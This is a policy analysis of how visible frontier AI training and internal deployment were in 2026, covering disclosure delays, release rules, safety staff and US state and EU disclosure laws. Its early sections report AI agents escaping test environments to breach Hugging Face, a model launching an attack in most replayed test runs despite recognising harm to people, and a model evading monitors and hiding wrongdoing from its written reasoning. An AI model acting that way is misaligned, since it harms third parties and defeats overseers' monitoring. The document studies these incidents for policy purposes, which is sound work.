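The Hugging Face breach became public fastest, and the victim disclosed it. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, on the Greek site Reporter.gr, cites a Financial Times report that the breach went unnoticed for more than a week. That can only be true of OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach by then.

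When a developer had to find and report the problem itself, the public waited longer. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, and the public learned of it more than three months later. The disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, so the earlier scandal may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records. The public waited about as long for a full account of the July test run by Britain's AI Security Institute, although ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions an earlier blog post by the institute about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in the same model.

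The outside tester and the developer worked together during the delay after that test, and they did learn much more than a short incident notice could have conveyed. Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the record and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The institute found that the model often acknowledged that it might harm a real person and carried on. Anthropic said that the attempted attack failed, and that for the test it had switched off the safeguards used in its public models.

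Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring were part of the problem in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. METR, which investigated the breach, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A disclosure duty would not have helped during those nine days, because OpenAI hadn't noticed what was happening and so couldn't have reported it.

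OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it covers, and a less careful developer could avoid using that extra compute. The monitoring may also become less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when testers told it to.

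These failures happened at two of the most closely watched AI companies, which makes it harder to argue that moving training to another commercial developer would make it much less visible. The argument is stronger for a covert military programme. After the Hugging Face breach, the victim was free to go public, and OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. A covert programme would probably have allowed neither. The table contains only incidents that somebody found and disclosed, so the true delays could be longer.

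### Whether release rules keep models inside

A rule that applies at release makes it harder to sell a model but no harder to use it internally. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June 2026 order in which President Trump told officials to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for 42 days before announcing it. Adding a 30-day wait at the end would have extended that to 72 days, but government testing alongside Anthropic's staff might not have lengthened the period at all.

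A wait of that length is unlikely to make a company keep a model to itself permanently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would earn $300 million a month for eight months, or $2.4 billion. A month's delay would cost $300 million, so releasing the model would still clearly be worthwhile. The rule would have to cost the company more than $2.4 billion before it preferred never to sell the model. If a model mainly speeds up the company's own research, sales are a smaller part of its value, and a rule that costs much less could lead the company not to release it.

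OpenAI's own safety policy once had a similar gap. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needed strong safeguards before deployment, but only a model at the next level, "Critical", needed them during development regardless of what the company planned to do with it. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion its staff had reached the night before.

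When OpenAI's stricter requirements began to cover internal work, the company paused Astra work that didn't meet them and, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed parts of both development and release. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. This is some evidence that a rule covering internal use removes the advantage of keeping a model internal. But OpenAI was applying its own policy just after a humiliating accident, and a company that resented a government's rule might behave differently.

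The American government briefly limited the release of powerful models in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for 19 days. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which then reached customers through a restricted two-week rollout. Officials lifted both limits after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

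For those few weeks, fewer outsiders could use the models, but the public already knew they existed. The limit on Anthropic barred all foreign citizens, including those who worked for American AI companies, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. A release rule with a nationality test can therefore reduce how many insiders, as well as customers, have access to a model.

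None of this is good evidence that companies responded by holding back their next models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI launched Astra two days later. The limits were too brief and unpredictable for companies to plan around, and nobody knows what either company would have released, or when, without the limits.

The clearer loss was to public knowledge of the government's own role, because the White House decided to keep its testing framework secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* criticizes the secrecy because outsiders won't know which companies take part, what the tests measure or how officials reach a decision. Some officials now see powerful models earlier than before, but one more stage of development is hidden from the public.

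### Cost, caution and commercial advantage

Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep a model in-house, such as limited computing capacity. OpenAI said it needed more capacity before it could offer Astra widely and expected to widen access within days, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reporter.gr. Anthropic's Fable 5 is larger, slower and more expensive than its previous public model, and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted that high demand might force Anthropic to remove it from ordinary subscriptions.

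Caution best explains why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, two months before the government's limits. It did so because the skills that help defenders find security flaws also help attackers. The company says its safety policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic gave up revenue by restricting the model, although announcing that a product is too powerful to sell is also good publicity. It eventually found a way to sell Fable 5, a comparable model with extra safeguards, and published that model's system card on 9 June, 105 days after its staff had begun using Mythos Preview.

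Commercial advantage is harder to separate from caution, because the same safeguard can serve both. Fable 5 blocks many requests about biology and cyberattacks, as well as advanced machine-learning work that might help a rival train a frontier model. These blocks affect something like 5 percent of ordinary queries, according to thezvi, who thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons for all of them. Anthropic's researchers can still use its models to build the next one, so their advantage continues after release, and the number of days between internal use and release understates it.

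When a delay should end depends on its cause. A delay caused by a shortage of computing power should end when new chips arrive, one caused by caution when safeguards are ready, and one caused by a rule when officials lift the rule, as happened with Fable 5 in June. A delay for commercial advantage has no natural end, which makes it the most worrying of the four for visibility. On the evidence so far, rules explain a few weeks of restricted access in the summer of 2026, and the companies' own reasons explain most of the rest.

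### The model Britain didn't test

Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to its previous major models, but not to Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did give similar American organisations access. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra before its release that same week.

Anthropic hasn't confirmed its reasons. Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked the company to withhold the model, according to Minval Politika's account of the Financial Times report, but this is also unconfirmed. Anthropic did say that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access for partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible, which fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it.

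If the officials are right, American limits on foreign access deprived an allied government of early access to a powerful model, even though the model never moved and its developer broke no rule. The British institute is one of the most experienced testers in the world, and its work with Mythos 5 had produced some of the most useful evidence about how these models misbehave. If Anthropic made the decision alone, the weakness is that testing is voluntary, as a law firm's note published by Mondaq suggests. No British law required Anthropic to submit the model, so Britain could only ask it to.

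## Where safety-minded researchers work and what difference they make

The break-even calculation gave displaced work a risk of 2, partly because less careful people would do it. That is right only if careful people work mainly where a rule applies and make the work there safer. Rough counts show where some of them work. The evidence that they make the work safer comes mostly from a few well-reported cases in 2026.

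### Counting safety staff

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, tried to count the people who work on AI safety at the leading companies. The companies declined to give her figures, so Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, estimated them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her column, the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a secondary account, puts OpenAI at about 200 and xAI at two or three, which would leave roughly 50 at Google DeepMind.

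All the companies that replied said the estimates were too low, though none offered a better number. Anthropic said all its key teams did some safety work. But Glass.ai's count was also generous in some ways. It included outsiders who report bugs for a reward, fellows on temporary contracts and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. Staff in that last group do useful work but may have no say in whether the company trains a more dangerous model.

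Glass.ai's figures show large differences in safety staffing among companies that face much the same laws. A project that moved from OpenAI to xAI would go from a company with about 200 safety staff to one with two or three, without leaving the United States. Glass.ai didn't include any Chinese companies in its count, so its figures can't show whether work displaced to China would have fewer safety staff.

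A count of job titles also misses worried people in other jobs. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic became the best known of 2026, did pretraining research. More than 1,300 employees signed the July letter on pacing AI research, over three times as many as Glass.ai found in safety jobs. Signing a letter is much easier than objecting to a launch, though, and the two counts aren't quite comparable because the letter's signatories included staff at Meta, which Glass.ai left out.

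Headcount is also a poor measure of resources. OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research under a new team, and dissolved the team within a year. Companies are also hiring quickly for other work, so a safety team can grow and still become a smaller share of the company. Epoch AI found that in about a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's vacancies and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's.

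Some safety staff who leave one leading developer go to another. Andrea Vallone, a senior safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026 to become head of preparedness, a job advertised at up to $555,000 a year (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). If a rule stopped training at one company, some of its careful staff would probably move to a rival. These moves can't be used to check Belrose's prediction that the least careful people would leave first, because no rule caused them.

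### Finding faults

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what safety research can contribute. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning as they work, and its researchers read those notes to reconstruct what the agents had done. Two of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped lead a 2025 paper urging developers to preserve this kind of record, according to *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Mint. Without the notes, the investigators would have had to infer the agents' motives from their actions alone.

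But this explanation came after the damage. Employees had raised worries about security and monitoring with executives before some agents escaped their test environments, according to a New York Times report relayed in Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. It isn't clear that acting on those warnings would have prevented the July break-in, but weaknesses remained even though OpenAI had staff who could see them.

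### Arguing for delay

Companies sometimes delay models for safety reasons. Meta held back Muse, a model built to act as an agent, from April until September, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reported. The role of safety staff in these decisions is uncertain. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described his company's decision as day-to-day work, and OpenAI had just had a series of public accidents that would have worried any executive.

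David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major launches, resigned in October 2026 after deciding that arguing from inside wasn't working. He wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but the pace of work made that next to impossible. OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. The cancelled Astra launch supports that reply, though OpenAI could still be rushing its other models.

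The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was a collective version of the same argument. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked for tools to slow down, which is a much weaker request than asking anyone to slow down now. They also acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down by itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

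The letter is poor evidence of staff overruling their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter therefore probably shows what executives already found acceptable, though it also makes it harder for them to dismiss a later request to slow down.

### Refusing work

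An employee can also refuse to do the work, which can harm the company because the field has few top researchers. The table lists the best-known resignations of 2026.

| Person | Job | Left | Main stated concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoë Hitzig | Research scientist, OpenAI | February | Advertising could lead ChatGPT to put engagement above users' welfare |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February | Constant pressure to set values aside |
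| Josh Engels | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | August | Nobody knows how to make self-improving AI safe |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | September | Companies are racing to self-improving superintelligence |
| David Robinson | Safety transparency lead, OpenAI | October | Too little care between launches |

Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what it would do as the race tightened. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what an insider expected than of a fault he had witnessed.

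Pressure from researchers has changed some decisions. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says the progress of its technology drives its policies, and executives had other reasons to change course, including a growing political backlash. None of these decisions directly changed how OpenAI trained a model.

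Other refusals had no visible effect on company policy. Sharma led a safety team at Anthropic, but the company dropped its promise to pause in the month he resigned. A resignation also removes a careful person from the work. Karnofsky feared that a badly designed law would drive out the people most concerned about the risks, but these people left without any such law in place.

### Alerting outsiders

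Information that reaches outsiders can have a much larger effect than an internal memo. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR's investigators worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, with Korbak as their technical contact. Coxon read METR's report and resigned days later. His posts drew more than 125 million views, and within a week Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman agreed. Amodei had already signed the July letter, so Coxon probably had more effect on the timing of Amodei's call and the size of its audience than on Amodei's opinion.

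The three researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn had less success. Balesni, one of the three, had proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. He discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive, and shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. OpenAI later investigated a leak about its model designs and dismissed Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang. The company says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not punish them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

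The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. There may be good reasons both for a company to investigate a leak of its most valuable designs and for a safety researcher to discuss them with an outside expert. Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Whistleblower laws may protect an employee who reports a danger, but people who aren't sure what they are allowed to discuss will tend to say less.

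### A careful developer's reason to continue

According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt they had to build the technology themselves because they believed nobody else would act responsibly, which is the displacement argument applied to one company.

Anthropic's first safety policy committed the company to pause, as GovAI describes. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with plans the company would follow regardless of what its rivals did, and recommendations for the whole industry that it would not promise to follow alone.

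Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, the danger levels turned out to be ambiguous. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models appeared before it finished. Second, governments moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

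The difficulty of measurement justifies rewriting the tests, but it is a weak reason to drop the promise to pause, because Anthropic could have kept the promise for cases where it remained unsure. The argument about rivals does more to justify dropping it, though Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that a situation where a careful developer pauses while less careful ones press on had not yet arisen. The policy does contain further commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident its competitors are doing the same.

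Critics saw a company abandoning a promise before it became hard to keep. Karnofsky, defending the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wanted people to judge each revision on its merits without presuming that any change was bad. That is reasonable for an ordinary policy, but rivals and governments are supposed to rely on a promise to pause, and they can't if the company may revise it when competition gets harder.

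David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has a different objection. He thinks companies that fear superintelligence could agree not to build it, without demanding a law first. Such an agreement would ease some of a company's worry about being the only one to pause, but it would not bind any company, at home or abroad, that refused to sign.

The argument for continuing depends on how much of a careful developer's work rivals would take over if it stopped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the careful developer does a quarter of all frontier training at a risk of 0.6 per unit, and its rivals do the rest at a risk of 1 per unit. Total risk is 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90. If the careful developer stops, total risk rises only if rivals take over more than 60 percent of its work.

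| Effect of the careful developer on its rivals | Share of its work that rivals must take over before stopping raises risk |
|---|---|
| Makes them 10% safer | 30% |
| None | 60% |
| Makes them 10% more dangerous | 90% |

So even a small influence on rivals can decide the matter. Anthropic says its first policy made rivals safer, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Coxon thinks rivals also influence Anthropic, and warned that excessive fear of OpenAI and China was becoming a justification for moving faster. Both could be right, and nobody has measured the net effect.

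Anthropic's position would be more convincing if it wanted governments to be able to make every AI company stop. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, podcast host Rob Wiblin criticises a federal bill that Anthropic drafted. He says that only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt training under the bill, only for an imminent risk, and that the order would expire after 45 days. He accepts that Anthropic has reason to distrust an administration that has been hostile to it. But if Anthropic can't stop alone, as it says, somebody else has to be able to stop its rivals, and the draft would have made that difficult.

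### Who would staff a state project

Dean Ball doubts that a "Manhattan Project" for AI could employ foreign nationals, who he says make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories (Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*). He gives no source for the figure, and uses it to argue that America would lose talent if it nationalised the companies. If half of the 373 people in Glass.ai's count were foreign, a project limited to citizens could recruit at most about 190 of them, and its safety work would lack the others' experience even if everyone eligible joined.

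Some researchers would refuse. According to Curi, researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon in 2026. Others might prefer a public project to a private one. Coxon objected to a private company launching such a gamble from its internal chat, which is as much about who decides as about the technology.

Safety-minded researchers who did join would have less power than they have now. A researcher with scarce skills can threaten to leave OpenAI for Anthropic, but a single national project would have no domestic rival they could join. Secrecy rules would prevent a public resignation like Coxon's or a visit like METR's. Staff could still look for faults and argue for delay, but they would depend on the same few officials to listen.

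A secret company project could keep its foreign staff because it wouldn't need security clearances. It might also keep most of its safety team but tell very few of them about the newest model. The headcount would then look unchanged even though hardly anyone was checking the dangerous work.

### Influence or reassurance

Safety staff can make a company look careful even when it isn't. Robinson's reports gave the public real information about OpenAI's models, but they also accompanied launches by a company he came to think was not careful enough. His job was to describe the risks, and doing it well may have made the launches easier to accept.

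The displacement argument depends on safety staff having real influence. If they and outside scrutiny together halve the risk of frontier training, work that loses both becomes twice as dangerous, which gives the figure of 2. If the two together cut the risk by only a fifth, displaced work is 1.25 times as dangerous, and the strict rule's limit rises from 29 percent to about 62 percent. Anyone who agrees with Robinson that insiders can't change much therefore has less reason to worry about driving training away from them.

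Better evidence would be a record of how often safety staff objected to a training run or a launch, what they asked for, and what the company then did. It would have to include objections that led to changes the company didn't announce, since outsiders are least likely to hear about those successes. Companies that wouldn't tell Olson how many safety staff they had are unlikely to volunteer such a record.

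## Disclosure rules in force and what they have revealed

Companies rarely volunteer unflattering facts about their safety work, so several legislatures have begun to require them to disclose some. California and the European Union already require disclosures from frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. All four sets of rules deal mainly with how a developer manages risk. They require much less disclosure about how it trains its models, and most of what they require about internal deployment goes to officials in confidence.

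### Who must report what

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a model, and an ordinary system card can serve as one.

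The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same definitions. Europe's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet the European Act's duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
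|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties need revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Developers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP |
| What triggers a report | Release, a quarterly date, an incident | The same, plus registration every two years | The same, plus yearly registration and a yearly audit | Crossing the threshold, placing on the market, a material change, an incident |
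| Reported about training | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Notice that a model will cross the threshold; a public summary of training data for models on the market |
| Reported about internal deployment | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | Mainly the developer's general safety framework |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; also the Attorney General for incidents | European Commission |
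| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Varies with severity |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff, plus general state law | None in the Act | Safety staff, plus any employee who reports a violation | The EU's general whistleblower directive |

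All three states also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert. WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to start registering in November, before the rest of the Act takes effect. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois penalties in the table come from the General Assembly's earlier engrossed text, which also set a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register.

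The public would learn almost nothing about training from the three state laws. A transparency report must list the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. These rules would not force a company to state its compute or explain its methods, so the fact that Anthropic's 245-page system card has only one page on training does not indicate a breach. A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about their training data, but only for systems they make available to the public, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

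California's transparency reports go on a public website. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, under which similar disclosures go to regulators. European officials can therefore expect more detail than Californians, but European academics and journalists may not see that detail.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters. Legislators also cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and took risk assessments of internally used models out of the public reports, according to a California Legislature analysis of the late changes. The last change reduced visibility the most, because it left the public with no regular source of information about models that companies use only internally.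 Lawmakers again softened a rule before any company had to decide whether to leave, although industry pressure may not have been the reason.

### A model that is never released

An imaginary company, Alder, illustrates how much the rules would reveal about internal deployment. It is based in San Francisco and earns $5 billion a year from its older models. The year is 2028, so every duty in the table applies. On 3 January, Alder starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes 100,000 H100s about two months at 40 percent of their top speed. From 1 April to 30 September, its staff in San Francisco and New York use the model to write code and run experiments. Alder never offers the model to anyone else.

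No state official learns about the model in January. Alder became a frontier developer under California's definition when it first started a training run this large, but it doesn't have to announce new ones. The disclosure statements it has filed in New York and Illinois identify the company, its offices, its main owners and contacts for officials, but they don't have to name its models. Officials in both states can decide what else the statements must contain, so they could require a list of models without a new law.

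European officials might be the first to hear about the model. If the AI Act covers it, Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP, so the notice would arrive by mid-January. Whether the Act applies depends on how Alder uses the model. Kwon and Casper think that using a model inside a working AI system in the EU would usually bring it under the Act, even if only the developer's own staff use it. The Commission should therefore know about the model if Alder's Dublin office has access, but it may never hear of it if only staff in the US use it.

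The states could first learn about the new model from Alder's quarterly summaries. Alder's framework must explain how it reviews risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". If Alder finishes its assessment in March, the summary it sends on 31 March could cover the new model. If it finishes a few days later, officials may have to wait until 30 June, almost six months after training began. In California, Alder can also set "another reasonable schedule" by writing to the state. If it chose to report every March and September, an assessment that missed the March summary would reach California just as staff stopped using the model. New York and Illinois would have to approve any change to the quarterly schedule.

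The summary could be short. None of the three laws requires it to include the model's training compute, its test scores, the number of staff using it or the systems it can access. A developer could cover several models in one paragraph.

| Who | When they first learn of Alder's model | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| California | 31 March to 30 June, or later if Alder sets a slower schedule | A confidential summary |
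| New York | 31 March to 30 June, because staff there use the model | A confidential summary |
| Illinois | 31 March to 30 June | A confidential summary, then a redacted audit report |
| European Commission | By mid-January if the Act applies, otherwise perhaps never | Notice of the compute and a general safety framework |
| The public | Perhaps never | Possibly a reference in the published audit |

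Suppose that on 10 June, agents running on Alder's model break into another company's network and steal data, but nobody is hurt. Alder might not have to report this to any state. The state laws count an incident as "critical" if it causes death or injury in certain ways or amounts to a catastrophe. Without that kind of harm, an incident counts if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A data theft that cost the victim $50 million would not qualify by itself. The same gap might have excused OpenAI from reporting its agents' attack on Hugging Face, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the laws describe. The European Code is better on this point because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if the developer never releases the model, provided the AI Act applies to it.

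If the incident did count as critical and Alder recognised it the same day, Alder would have to report it to New York and Illinois by 13 June and to California by 25 June. The 72-hour period starts when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that a critical incident has occurred. A developer with poor monitoring could therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

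Suppose Alder has no older models to sell and is funded by $5 billion from investors. Because it has no revenue, it wouldn't count as a large frontier developer in any of the three states. It would not have to publish a framework, send summaries or hire an auditor. It would still have to report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. A revenue test is therefore weakest for companies that never release anything, which outsiders have the fewest other ways to observe. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending would cover Alder.

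A government programme would fall further outside the rules. All three states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If Alder did the same work for the Pentagon, state officials could stop receiving even the quarterly summary.

### Why officials would miss so much

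Kwon and Casper examined the California, New York and EU rules as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps, all of which affect Alder.

One problem is that the rules' scope is unclear. None of the state laws defines "extensive" internal use, so Alder could say that fifty engineers testing a model were still doing research, even if the model was already writing much of the company's code. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so Alder could avoid it for an internal model by denying its New York staff access. In Europe, the AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it covers models only when a company places them on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through a passage in the Act's preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system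 that goes into service. On that reading, the developer might also owe regulators a detailed Model Report, but Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to receive mainly a general description of the developer's safety processes.

Fixed reporting points are another problem, because an internal model can change every day. A company might assess its model in January, then spend February training it on company code and connecting it to more tools. By March, the model could be much more capable than when it was assessed. The state laws let each developer decide when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure, and the European Code relies on the developer to judge whether its earlier safety case still holds. A series of small changes might never trigger a report, even if together they made the model far more dangerous.

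This seems to weaken the case for reports on fixed dates, which discourage companies from avoiding tests. But the main problem with the quarterly summaries is that they have to contain so little. If Alder had to list every test it ran, every large change it made and every new permission it gave the model, officials could still reconstruct what happened from a report three months later. Requiring companies to report major changes within days as well would shorten the delay.

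Regulators still don't know what to ask for, because they can't demand test results for an internal model without knowing that it exists. Officials in New York and Illinois learn from registration which companies to contact, but not what those companies are running. California's law doesn't identify the companies for officials. A proposed federal law would have given officials access to code and model weights, but they would first have had to identify the developer.

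Officials can't easily check the summaries they receive. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in California or New York for verifying companies' claims about their internal models. Officials may also lack the expertise to do so. California sends the summaries to an agency that usually handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes, and New York sends them to its banking and insurance regulator. Both agencies could hire specialists, and New York will charge the large developers for the cost of running its new office.

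### Auditors and employees

Illinois's law, passed after Kwon and Casper wrote, has the best answer so far to the problem of verification. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. California and New York only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a self-described policy commitment.

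The auditor checks the framework, the transparency reports and the quarterly summaries, and must see unredacted versions of anything the developer has published in redacted form. In Alder's case, an outsider could check whether the company followed its own rules before giving staff the model. But the Illinois law doesn't require the auditor to check whether the company reported its incidents, because the reporting duty is in a different part of the law. It also doesn't require the auditor to test the model, and a company that followed a weak framework could still pass.

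Alder must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive a redacted copy, so the auditor may know more than the government. Because the audit is annual, it could easily begin after Alder has stopped using the model.

An employee could speak up much sooner. California bars developers from punishing staff who warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These special protections cover only people responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A pretraining researcher, as Jacob Coxon was, might not qualify, though general Californian law protects other employees who report violations. The special protections also don't cover warnings to independent researchers or journalists.

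California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same requirements in Illinois as going beyond California's. The more important difference is that Illinois also changed its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith, without listing who may receive the disclosure. On its face, this is much broader than California's protection, but it may do little for a researcher in San Francisco, and it covers violations of the law, not dangers that are legal.

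### Promises to the government and the public

The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. The White House has kept its framework for pre-release model testing under the June 2026 order secret, so outsiders can't tell which companies have started or with what access. Anthropic reportedly gave American organisations early access to Mythos 5.1 in September, but it isn't clear whether they tested it under the order. The arrangement would make no difference to Alder, because Alder never releases the model.

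On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor might learn about an internal model like Alder's, but unlike the Illinois law, the accord gives the public no legal right to see even a redacted report.

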